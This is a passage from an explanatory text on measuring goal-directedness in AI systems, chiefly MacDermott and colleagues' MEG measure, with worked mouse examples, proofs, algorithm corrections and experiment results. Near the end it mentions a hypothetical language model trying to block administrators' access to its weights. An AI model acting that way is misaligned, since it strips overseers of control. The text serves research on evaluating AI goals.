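An observer who has a record of runs but doesn't know the policy can average over the runs instead. The resulting estimate approaches the right value as the record grows, but on a short record it tends to be too high, because the observer picks β to fit those same runs. This makes the estimate biased, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. For example, a mouse that decides by tossing a coin has a MEG of 0, but if it happens to approach in seven of ten runs, the estimate is 0.08. Since the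 estimate can't fall below 0, low estimates from other records can't offset this error.

The score depends on the mouse's policy only through its expected utility. Substituting the formula for π_β gives

E_π[log π_β(D | S)] = β × E_π[U] − log(exp(β) + exp(−β))

and Gleave and Toyer derive a general version for Markov decision processes. The lopsided mouse therefore has a MEG of 0.19 as well, although it is easier to predict than the even one. A mouse that always goes left has an expected utility of 0 and a MEG of 0, although anyone who has watched it for a while can predict it perfectly. MEG counts only the predictability that comes from supposing the goal.

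### Scale, bounds and influence

The first of three properties of MEG that MacDermott and colleagues prove is that it stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by a nonzero number or a constant is added to it. Policies that had equal expected utility before the change still do afterward, so the most random policy at each level of expected utility is the same, and only its β can change. Unlike an agent that doesn't know its own utility function, an observer using MEG can ignore the scales of the candidate utility functions, because the observer scores each one separately.

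Second, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each. It can't fall below 0 because random choice is always in the maximum entropy set. It reaches the upper bound if the agent follows the only optimal policy. If the mouse could move in four directions and always took the only one that led to cheese, its MEG would be log 4, or 1.39. If two directions led to cheese and the mouse always took the same one, its MEG would be 0.69, because we can't predict which of the two it will take just by assuming it wants cheese.

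Third, an agent's MEG is 0 for any utility function it cannot influence. If utility depends only on the weather, every policy of the mouse has the same expected utility. The maximum entropy set then contains only the most random policy, which is to choose uniformly at random, so assuming the mouse has this goal predicts its behaviour no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute what this zero means. In a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. They accept that MEG is 0 there, but point out that 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, and MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat a low MEG as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which the system may still have. Testing whether the mouse has the goal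 requires a grid with cheese.

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that the answer depends on how the modeller formalises the case. The graph may well have an arrow from the move to the result, so the theorem as stated need not apply. But its proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. That is true here, so MEG is 0 with or without the arrow. MEG could be positive only if the utility function distinguished between falling in from the left and from the right.

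Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in ability. Their own measure compares what the agent gains over random choice with what it would gain if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

R is the agent's return, R₀ is the return from random choice, and R_c is the best return possible at the agent's level of ability, estimated from subtasks. For example, if a language model has to use noisy measurements to build the tallest two-block tower, a separate subtask tests how accurately it can estimate the height of one block. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 did not use their abilities fully, often because they took too few measurements.

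If the mouse has poor eyesight, mistakes the side one time in five and always goes where it thinks the cheese is, its GD is 0.6/0.6 = 1. If it sees perfectly but still goes to the wrong side one time in five, its GD is 0.6. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases, as long as the diagram has it observe the true position of the cheese. A modeller who knows about the poor eyesight can instead add an observation that is wrong a fifth of the time and draw an arrow from it to the decision. The mouse then follows the only optimal policy for what it observes, and its MEG rises to 0.69. MEG can therefore account for limits on an agent's perception, but only if the modeller includes them in the diagram.

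### Inverse reinforcement learning and the scale of utility

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring reward functions that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. The observer picks some features of behaviour, such as cheese obtained and steps taken, and records their averages. The method finds the most random policy with the same averages. This policy has the same form as π_β, with a weighted sum of the features in place of β × U, and the observer interprets the weights as the agent's utility function. The method treats departures from the best action as random mistakes.

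If the mouse's utility is the only feature, the method fits a weight of log 2 to the mouse that approaches with probability 0.8, which gives the same policy as MEG. The two methods differ when an observer wants to know how well a specific utility function predicts behaviour. The simplest approach is to put that function directly into the formula, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, but then the score depends on the units in which utility is measured.

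| | Mouse that always approaches | Mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with U | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| Score with 2 × U | −0.018 | −0.82 |
| Best score over all β | 0 | −0.50 |
| MEG | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Doubling the utilities raises the predicted probability of approaching from 0.88 to 0.98. This improves the prediction for the first mouse, which always gets the cheese, but makes it worse than a coin toss for the second. MacDermott and colleagues quote the scores of −0.13 and −0.018 beside a MEG of 0.19, but these scores fit the first mouse, whose MEG is 0.69.

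The older method also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Researchers often replace the sum with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the method then loses its maximum-entropy justification, although it still seems to work well in practice. MEG fixes only the expected utility, which can be computed for any utility function, so the justification holds whether or not the function is linear.

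### From one candidate to many

A trained AI system's utility function may differ from its training reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theory that could predict the utility function from the training process as an important future advance. Until such a theory exists, an observer has to consider many candidate utility functions.

MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a parametric-utility CID by taking the highest score of any candidate:

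MEG_Θ(π) = max_θ MEG_θ(π)

The mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 when θ is +1 or −1 and 0 when θ is 0, so its MEG for this set is the maximum, 0.19. Adding candidates to the set can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the number means little unless the reader knows which candidates the set contains.

If the observer has no list of candidate utility functions, they only need to name the target variables, which are the variables the agent might care about. The candidates are then all utility functions of those variables. If T is the mouse's only target variable, the three values of θ cover all the candidates.

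The target variables may include some that the agent can't influence, as long as it can influence at least one. MacDermott and colleagues mention agents that receive an instruction as an example. Suppose a mouse is trained to fetch the cheese when a bell rings and to avoid it otherwise, and the bell rings half the time. The mouse gets the cheese in half of all runs, as it would if it chose at random, so its MEG for T is 0 even though it always obeys. If the bell is also a target variable, one candidate utility function gives +1 when the outcome matches the bell and −1 when it doesn't, and the mouse's MEG is 0.69.

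Considering too few candidate utility functions can also hide a pattern in an agent's mistakes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. An observer whose only candidate rewards reaching the goal would treat these moves as random errors, whereas a candidate that also gives the key some value might predict them.

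A set of candidates can also be too broad. If the mouse's own move is a target variable, even the mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score, since it may like going left.

### Wanting something and wanting to avoid it

The mouse scored 0.19 both for wanting cheese and for disliking it. Multiplying a utility function by a negative number reverses the agent's preferences but leaves MEG unchanged, because β can be negative. A mouse that pursues cheese with β = log 2 behaves exactly like one that pursues the absence of cheese with β = −log 2.

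MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident. Someone who gets every question wrong in a long true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers. They concede that one might prefer to call such behaviour negatively goal-directed, and describe a signed variant:

signed MEG = sign(E_π[U] − E_unif[U]) × MEG

where E_unif[U] is the expected utility of choosing at random. The table gives both versions for the utility function of a mouse that wants cheese.

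| Policy | Expected utility | Best β | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approach | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Approach with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | log 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Toss a coin, or always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approach with probability 0.2 | −0.6 | −log 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| Always flee | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

If a set of candidate utility functions includes the opposite of every candidate, as the set of all utility functions on some target variables does, its highest signed score equals its highest unsigned score. The observer then needs the sign only to choose between two opposite candidates. If some opposites are missing, the sign can also change the maximum. Suppose the observer considers only wanting cheese and indifference. A mouse that always flees scores 0.69 on the unsigned measure, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that it wants cheese. On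 the signed measure, it scores −0.69 for wanting cheese and 0 for indifference, so the maximum is 0.

An observer can use the unsigned measure alone to test whether a recommender has the goal of influencing its users' opinions in some direction, but needs the sign to claim that the goal is to spread a particular opinion.

### Means that look like ends

As the last section explained, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable that lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The agent need not look goal-directed towards that variable. Let M be the mouse's final position, so that the arrows run from D to M and from M and S to T. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an instrumental control incentive on M. But it ends up on each side half the time, as a mouse that tossed a coin would, so its MEG for M is 0, although its MEG for T is 0.69.

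MacDermott and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the variables in between d-separate the decisions from the target. Call this set of variables Z. (They call it S, which here is the position of the cheese.) If Z d-separates D from T, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_Z(D)

The agent looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. The means is called a pseudo-terminal goal because behaviour alone doesn't distinguish it from something the agent wants for its own sake. M alone doesn't meet the condition, since the path D ← S → T bypasses it, but M and S together do. The mouse's MEG for the pair is 0.69.

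The proof takes any utility function on T and builds one on Z that gives every policy the same expected utility. Each state z of Z gets the average utility of what follows from it:

U_Z(z) = Σ_t P(t | z) × U_T(t)

Because Z blocks every path between D and T, P(t | z) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. For any policy π we therefore have

E_π[U_T] = Σ_z P_π(z) × Σ_t P(t | z) × U_T(t) = Σ_z P_π(z) × U_Z(z) = E_π[U_Z]

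Since the two functions give every policy the same expected utility, they also have the same maximum entropy policy at each level of expected utility. So every maximum entropy policy for a utility function on T is also one for some utility function on Z. If Π_T and Π_Z are the two sets of maximum entropy policies, then Π_T ⊆ Π_Z, so the best prediction in Π_Z is at least as good as the best in Π_T. The printed proof reverses this inclusion at the end, but its argument establishes Π_T ⊆ Π_Z, as the theorem requires.

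For example, let H be whether the mouse is full the next morning. It is full with probability 0.9 if it got the cheese and 0.3 if it didn't, and its utility is +1 if it is full and −1 if it is hungry. T d-separates D from H, so the construction applies:

U_T(cheese) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

U_T(no cheese) = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

The mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Calculating directly from H gives the same figure, since the mouse is full with probability 0.78 and hungry with probability 0.22. The new function is 0.6 times the original, plus 0.2, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 for both T and H.

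MEG can also be strictly higher for a means than for the end it serves. Suppose there is cheese on one side and nuts on the other, both equally filling, and the mouse always chooses cheese. Its move does not affect H, so its MEG is 0 for H but 0.69 for the kind of food it gets.

The theorem requires d-separation in the graph, and independence in the observed data is not enough. For example, the mouse's place M records its move D, so once we know M, D gives no further information about T. But P(T | M) depends on the policy. A mouse found on the left has the cheese with probability 0.8 if it follows our policy and 0.5 if it tosses a coin. The construction would then give a different utility function for each policy, and the proof would fail.

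MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This requires tomorrow's state to include everything through which today's decisions affect next week's. If a mouse can hide cheese and the observer records only how full the mouse is tomorrow, today's decisions can affect next week's state through the hidden cheese, which the observer doesn't record, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

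Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese has the goal of eating cheese or of staving off hunger. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through the cheese, the first goal will always have at least as high a MEG score as the second, so MEG can't show that the second is the goal instead.

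## How is the measure computed, and what did the experiments find?

A short calculation gives the best β for a mouse that moves once. When an agent makes many moves, how much utility a wrong move loses depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a model of its behaviour has to account for its later moves. MacDermott and colleagues give two algorithms, one for a single utility function and one for a class of candidates. Both apply to Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the complete state of its environment before each move.

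A Markov decision process can be drawn as a CID with three nodes at each of n time steps: a state S_t, a decision D_t and a utility U_t. Arrows run from S_t to D_t and U_t, and from S_t and D_t to the next state. A decision therefore affects utility only through later states, and the last decision affects nothing. The mouse that sees the cheese fits this pattern, with the result of its move included in the second state, but the mouse that only smells the cheese does not fit because it decides without knowing the state.

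### Soft value iteration

Ordinary value iteration finds an optimal policy by working backwards. It starts at the last step and gives each state the value of the best action available there, then does the same for the step before. Soft value iteration, which comes from Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the best value with a smoothed maximum:

Q_t(d, s) = E[U_t + V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) | D_t = d, S_t = s]

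V_t(s) = (1/β) × log Σ_d exp(β × Q_t(d, s))

Q_t(d, s) is the value of taking action d in state s, V_t(s) is the value of the state, and V is 0 after the last step. The model policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t(d, s)). As β goes to infinity, V approaches the value of the best action, and as β goes to minus infinity, it approaches the value of the worst. At β = 0, the formula for V does not apply and the policy is uniform.

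Suppose the mouse must turn right at two junctions to reach the cheese, with utility +1 if it gets there and −1 if it doesn't, and let β be log 2. At the second junction, after a correct first turn, the weight exp(β × Q) is 2 for right and 1/2 for left, so the mouse turns right with probability 0.8. After a wrong first turn, both moves lead to −1 and have weight 1/2. At the first junction, the weight of each turn is the sum of the weights that follow it, which is 2.5 for right and 1 for left. The mouse therefore turns right with probability 2.5/3.5 ≈ 0.71, and gets the cheese with probability 0.71 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57. If chance plays no part in the environment, as here, each complete route has a probability proportional to exp(β × U).

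MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, each attainable expected utility has exactly one most random policy, and that this policy has this form. They make a small error in the proof when they describe the most random policy with the highest attainable utility as choosing evenly among the best actions at each step. For example, two first moves might be equally good, but one leaves two good second moves and the other leaves only one. The most random optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over the three good routes, so it takes the first move that leaves two options two times in three. Soft value iteration gives the correct policy in the limit.

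### Adjusting β

The first algorithm starts with some value of β and computes the model policy by soft value iteration. It then compares the agent's expected utility with the model's, and changes β in proportion to the difference:

slope of the score in β = E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U]

If the agent's expected utility is higher than the model's, the algorithm increases β. It stops when the two expected utilities are equal, and the score at that point is the agent's MEG.

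For the mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, the target is an expected utility of 0.6. At β = 0, the model's expected utility is 0, so adding the full difference raises β to 0.6. The model's expected utility is then 0.54, and the next step raises β to 0.66. Another step raises it to 0.68, and β converges to log 2, or 0.693.

This search can't get stuck on a minor peak, because the score is a concave function of β: its slope never increases as β grows. MacDermott and colleagues state this without proof, but it follows from the recursion. If we put the model policy into the score, the values at successive steps cancel, which leaves

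E_π[Σ_t log π_β(D_t | S_t)] = β × E_π[U] − β × E[V_1(S_1)]

The first term is linear in β. Soft value iteration builds β × V_1 entirely from averages and logarithms of sums of exponentials, both of which preserve convexity, so β × V_1 is convex and subtracting it from the first term gives a concave function.

If the agent is optimal, the best β is usually infinite, so the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges. For the single-move mouse that always approaches, stopping at β = 3 gives a score of 0.691, compared with a limit of 0.693.

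### Adjusting the utility function as well

The second algorithm searches over β and the utility parameter θ together. It requires a class of utility functions that vary smoothly with θ, such as a neural network whose weights make up θ. In each round it computes the model policy for the current θ and β, then moves β as before and moves θ in the direction

g_θ = E_π[∇U_θ] − E_{π_β}[∇U_θ]

where ∇U_θ is the rate at which the utility changes with each component of θ. If θ is a table with one number for each square of a grid, this formula has a simple meaning. The entry for a square is the number of times the agent visits it in an average run, minus the number of times the model does. The algorithm raises the utility of squares that the agent visits more often than predicted and lowers that of squares it visits less often.

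The published pseudocode mistakenly gives the update as θ ← β + α × g_θ, where α is the step size. This would replace the candidate utility function with a value based on β in every round. The update should be θ ← θ + α × g_θ. The formula for g_θ also lacks a factor of β. The omission changes only the size of the step when β is positive, but it moves θ in the wrong direction when β is negative. Someone reimplementing the algorithm can restore the factor, or keep β positive if the class contains the opposite of every candidate.

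With a neural network, the score need not be concave in θ, so the search may stop at a local maximum. The score it finds still can't exceed the maximum over the class, so the algorithm gives a lower bound on MEG for that class, and also for all utility functions of the same variables. A high result is evidence of goal-directedness, but a low result may only mean that the search failed. When the expected utilities have to be estimated from samples, as in large environments, MacDermott and colleagues call the result an approximate lower bound.

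Representing the utility function as a table with one number per square avoids the problem. Once β is absorbed into those numbers, the score is concave in them for the same reason that it is concave in β. On a small grid, a modeller can therefore find the maximum over all utility functions of the agent's position without a neural network.

### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Both algorithms need the expected utility of the model policy, which may take actions the agent never takes. For example, a mouse that always turns left and always finds cheese leaves the same record of behaviour whether or not there is also cheese on the right. Its MEG for cheese is 0.69 if there is nothing on the right, but 0 if there is cheese there too, because any move would have succeeded.

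The analyst must therefore be able to run other policies in the environment, or in an accurate simulation, and measure the variables on which the candidate utility functions depend. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this access replaces an explicit causal model. The analyst doesn't have to draw the graph or worry about hidden common causes, because they can observe a policy's effects by running it.

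### CliffWorld with a growing goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The candidate utility functions were all the functions over states that a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units could represent.

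In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three and four squares along the top row and the back column. For each version, they computed the MEG of an optimal policy, first for the actual reward function ("known utility") and then for the network's candidate functions ("unknown utility"). The unknown-utility result is a mean over several runs, because the search depends on the network's random starting weights.

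| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are far above the mouse's 0.69 because they cover every decision in a run. With four possible moves, each decision adds at most 1.39, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions.

The known-utility score halves when the number of goal squares rises from one to four. In an environment without chance, the MEG of an optimal policy is the logarithm of the ratio of possible routes to optimal ones. For a mouse with four possible routes, MEG is log 4 if one route leads to cheese and log 2 if two do.

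But if a mouse always takes the same one of those two routes, its behaviour also fits a utility function that rewards only the cheese at the end of that route, and the score for that utility function is log 4 again. The unknown-utility score stays high in CliffWorld for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues plotted where the optimal policies spend their time and found that, even with four goal squares, the agent consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal. A utility function that rewards only that part is harder to satisfy than the actual reward function, so it predicts the agent's route more precisely.

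The unknown-utility figure in the first row of the table can't be a true maximum. The network has far more hidden units than the grid has squares, enough to reproduce the actual reward function, so the maximum over its candidates must be at least 37.8. The search averaged only 34.3, so it gave only a lower bound even on a grid of 40 squares. Reporting the mean makes the underestimate worse, because if every run gives a lower bound, the highest run gives the best one.

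MacDermott and colleagues describe the known-utility score as falling when the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 with three goal squares to 18.9 with four. One possible reason is that a larger goal can break ties between routes. A mouse with cheese on both sides scores 0 whatever it does. If the right side has two pieces and the mouse values both, going right becomes the only optimal move, and a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69. In CliffWorld, an extra goal square could make one of several equally good routes better than the rest, since the agent collects its reward at every step it spends in the goal. Another possible reason is that the search for β stopped too early in one of the two cases.

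### CliffWorld with a careless agent

The other experiment varied the quality of the policy. An ε-greedy policy makes a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
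| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the policy becomes more random, which MacDermott and colleagues expected. But the known-utility score falls surprisingly fast, from 37.8 for an optimal policy with one goal square to 2.4 for a policy that moves at random a tenth of the time.

The likely cause is the kind of mistake the agent makes. A soft-optimal policy often makes mistakes that lose little utility and hardly ever makes ones that lose a lot, while an ε-greedy policy makes both equally often. The goal lies next to the cliff, so one random step there can turn a reward of +10 into −10. Such accidents lower the agent's expected utility, and the model that matches this lower value is much more random than the agent.

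A small example shows the effect. A mouse can go to cheese worth +1, an empty corner worth −1 or a trap worth −10. It picks at random one time in ten and otherwise goes to the cheese. It gets the cheese 93% of the time, but its visits to the trap reduce its expected utility to 0.57. The model with the same expected utility gets the cheese only 79% of the time and almost never enters the trap. The mouse's MEG for this utility function is 0.58. A utility function that treats the trap as no worse than the empty corner predicts the mouse's behavior better and gives 0.81, even though the mouse is imperfectly pursuing the first function. The network in CliffWorld could similarly find a function with milder penalties, which would explain the gap between 2.4 and 26.1.

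At the other end of the table, MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a nearly random policy does not appear goal-directed towards any utility function over states. This is hard to confirm because the search gives only a lower bound. At ε = 0.7, an agent that has four moves and always treats the same one as best in a given square takes that move with probability 0.475. Predicting the move probabilities exactly would gain 0.12 per decision over a uniform guess, or more than 3 over 28 decisions, but the search found 0.10. Either no utility function over states predicts the policy well, or the search missed those that do.

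### Larger environments and later work

The experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. Soft value iteration computes a value for every action in every state at every time step, and the algorithms repeat this calculation each time they adjust β or θ. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and adding twenty yes-or-no features to its state would multiply the number of states by about a million.

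The amount of computation required depends on the environment rather than the agent, so a large neural network in a small grid is not especially difficult to measure. Arghal and colleagues had a language model with 20 billion parameters navigate grids of at most 225 squares, which is small enough for a table. For a known utility function, the first algorithm would need only the model's average utility over its runs. Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG but score the model by how often its moves are optimal and how far its choices diverge from an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues also used a measure other than MEG for language models.

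Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation becomes intractable when agents influence one another, for example if two mice compete for the same cheese and each must anticipate the other. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, its moves are part of the first mouse's environment, and the algorithms still apply once the state includes both mice. But if the second mouse adapts to each policy that the analyst tries for the first, the environment changes during the calculation.

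MacDermott and colleagues have published a notebook that computes MEG for any Markov decision process small enough to write as a table. They also hope to use a neural network's hidden states as inputs to the candidate utility functions, so that the measure would draw on more than the agent's behaviour.

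## How does the choice of candidates affect the result?

Adding candidate utility functions can never lower MEG, because the score of a set is that of its best member. Adding target variables can't lower it either, because the utility functions of the cheese and the weather include those that depend only on the cheese. An observer who is free to keep adding candidates can therefore make almost any predictable system look goal-directed.

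### Candidates that fit any behaviour

Suppose the utility function may depend on everything the mouse observes and does. For any policy π, one candidate is then

U = log π(D | S)

which is higher for the moves the mouse makes more often. (If it never makes some move, a very large negative number can stand in for the logarithm.) With β = 1, the maximum entropy policy for this candidate is π itself, because exp(log π) = π. No prediction can beat the agent's own policy, so

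MEG = log n − H(π)

where n is the number of options and H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The score now measures only how predictable the mouse is. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, so it gets the maximum, log n. With several decisions, the same argument applies to the sum over all of them.

| Mouse | MEG for T | MEG for D | MEG for S and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
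| Approaches with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always approaches on the left, 0.6 on the right | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues state that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. This holds in general only if the utility function may depend on what the agent observes as well as on D. In the table, the mouse that always approaches goes left half the time, so a utility function of D alone can't predict its moves.

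They give the example of a language model scored on the text it writes. The prompt is what the model observes, and each token (a word or part of a word) is a decision. A model that always writes its most probable next token is deterministic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token text would give it a MEG of 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082. It would get the same score if its weights were random and it wrote gibberish. If the model instead samples tokens from its probabilities, making the sampling less random raises the score, even if the model is no more purposeful.

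With a short record, even random behaviour can fit a candidate perfectly. Suppose an observer watches a mouse that chooses left or right by coin toss for ten runs, notes the time of each, and lets utility depend on the time and the move. A candidate can then assign higher utility to each of the ten moves the mouse made, such as left at 9:00 and right at 9:05, so the estimated MEG is 0.69 per run. This candidate would be useless for predicting the eleventh move.

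### Candidates that miss the goal

Leaving out a variable can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is straw on one side of the grid, placed independently of the cheese, and the mouse always fetches the straw for its nest. It gets the cheese half the time, so an observer who records only T computes a MEG of 0. With the straw as the target variable, the MEG would be 0.69.

If the straw usually lies beside the cheese, the observer may instead infer the wrong goal. When the two are on the same side 90% of the time, a mouse that always goes to the straw also gets the cheese 90% of the time, and its MEG for T is 0.37. It looks like a mouse that wants cheese and sometimes makes mistakes.

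Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that runs on a server and may be trying to block administrators' access to its weights. An evaluator who records only whether the model finishes its assigned tasks would have no candidate for that goal.

The result also depends on how much detail a variable records. Suppose an experimenter puts out four dishes in random order, one with cheddar, one with brie and two empty, and the mouse always goes to the brie. If T records only whether the mouse gets cheese, the best candidate splits its prediction between the two cheese dishes, and MEG is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. If T also records the kind of cheese, MEG is log 4 = 1.39. A mouse that picks either cheese at random scores 0.69 with both versions of T. If all four dishes held different cheeses, the first version of T would always have the same value, and every mouse would score 0 with it.

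A more detailed target variable can't lower the score, for the same reason that a larger set can't. The increase measures how much the kind of cheese helps to predict the choice. It is 0.69 for the brie-lover and 0 for the mouse that likes both cheeses equally. The level of detail of the decisions sets the score's upper limit. If the observer records only which half of the row the mouse goes to, no score can exceed log 2.

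MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. They mention that one can avoid trivial results by excluding the system's actions from the target variables or by penalising complicated utility functions.

### Excluding the agent's actions

In the CliffWorld experiments, the candidates were utility functions of the agent's position, not of its moves. Excluding actions this way works only if the remaining variables don't reproduce them. On a dry floor, the mouse's final position reveals its move, so the mouse that always goes left has a MEG of 0.69 with respect to utility functions of its position. Similarly, a transcript saved to disk reproduces a language model's text exactly, even though the file is part of the environment.

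A better choice is an outcome that many different actions can bring about, such as whether a program written by the model passes its tests. But every such choice excludes some real goals. For example, an observer who ignores the text itself can't detect that a model is trying to write in rhyme, and one who ignores the mouse's moves and position can't detect that it likes walking left.

### Penalising complicated candidates

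A prior can make a complicated candidate pay for its flexibility. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose in *Agents and Devices*, an observer can describe a system either as a device, by a mapping from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the two descriptions:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

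To find P(behaviour | agent), the observer averages over utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues report that the method uses a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to functions that can be described by shorter computer programs. Each extra bit of program length roughly halves the weight.

This removes the advantage of the candidate that fitted the coin-tossing mouse. Describing ten arbitrary moves takes about ten bits, which reduces the candidate's weight by a factor of 1,024. Its perfect prediction makes the record 1,024 times as probable as random choice does, so the two factors cancel. If "wants cheese" takes three bits and the mouse approaches in all ten runs, that candidate is favored over random choice by a factor of 1,024/8 = 128.

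Averaging also means that adding candidates can lower the result, since each new candidate takes some of the prior probability from the others.

The result also depends on whether agents are compared with devices. MEG compares a goal only with random choice, so the mouse that always goes left scores highly if the candidate goals include making particular moves. But "always go left" is also a very short description of a device, so the mouse's behaviour gives little reason to call it an agent. In a maze of 100 squares, a table of moves needs an entry for each of the 9,900 combinations of positions for mouse and cheese, while "wants cheese" stays just as short. The comparison should then favour the agent description, unless the observer also counts a short path-finding program as a device. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this comparison with the movements of an object in a toy grid world.

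They also model mistakes differently, using ε-greedy agents like the earlier mouse with cheese, an empty corner and a trap worth −10. Under MEG, that mouse's true utility function scored only 0.58, but it would score 0.81 with an ε-greedy prediction. If another mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 and the corner with probability 0.2, and never enters the trap, the ε-greedy prediction scores only 0.46 because it assigns equal probability to both mistakes, while MEG is 0.60. A candidate's score therefore depends on how the observer expects an agent with that goal to err.

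A complexity prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, so two observers using different languages can disagree about which goal is simpler. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every function, so any practical version of the prior has to use an approximation.

### Counting the reward functions that fit

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) also use probabilities, but they ask how easily a random reward function would have produced the policy. One of their measures takes the probability of getting the observed policy by drawing a reward function at random and then drawing a policy that is optimal for it. Goal-directedness is this probability divided by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing a policy directly at random. A policy that is optimal for many reward functions scores higher.

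In the maze from the section on incentives, a mouse turns left into a burrow or right into a hall with two rooms. A policy consists of a first turn and a choice of room, so there are four policies, and a random draw gives each a probability of 1/4. If the three places have random rewards, the two policies that turn right are optimal with probability 1/3 each and the two that turn left with probability 1/6 each. Dividing these by 1/4 gives a ratio of 4/3 for turning right and 2/3 for turning left. By this measure, a mouse that loves its burrow and always goes straight there is less goal-directed than a random policy is on average. The measure favours the same policies as Turner and colleagues' counting argument about power-seeking, and it has the same weakness, since real goals need not be spread evenly over the possible reward functions.

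To exclude convoluted reward functions, Xu and Rivera also consider sparse ones, which reward only a few randomly chosen transitions from one state to another. They divide the policy's probability under sparse rewards by its probability under unrestricted ones:

G(π) = P(π | sparse) / P(π | unrestricted)

If both kinds of reward function were equally likely beforehand, G gives the odds that the policy came from a sparse one, so a value of 3 means a probability of 75%. Explaining why a mouse runs to one square and stays there takes few rewards, but explaining why it tours ten squares in an odd order may take many.

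Sparsity also depends on how the modeller describes the world. Representing the goal of eating one piece of cheese needs only one reward if the model treats eating as a single event, but many if the model has a separate transition for each bite.

### Using the causal graph to limit the candidates

Many reward functions can fit the same finite record of behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning needs some way to narrow them down. Vassend suggests using the causal graph. The suggestion relies on a notion of conditional value:

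u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

This is what x adds to the total once y is fixed. Under Vassend's condition, once we fix a variable's direct effects, what it adds can depend only on those effects and its own causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for that reaction. Once we know whether the patient improved and whether the reaction occurred, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the drug.

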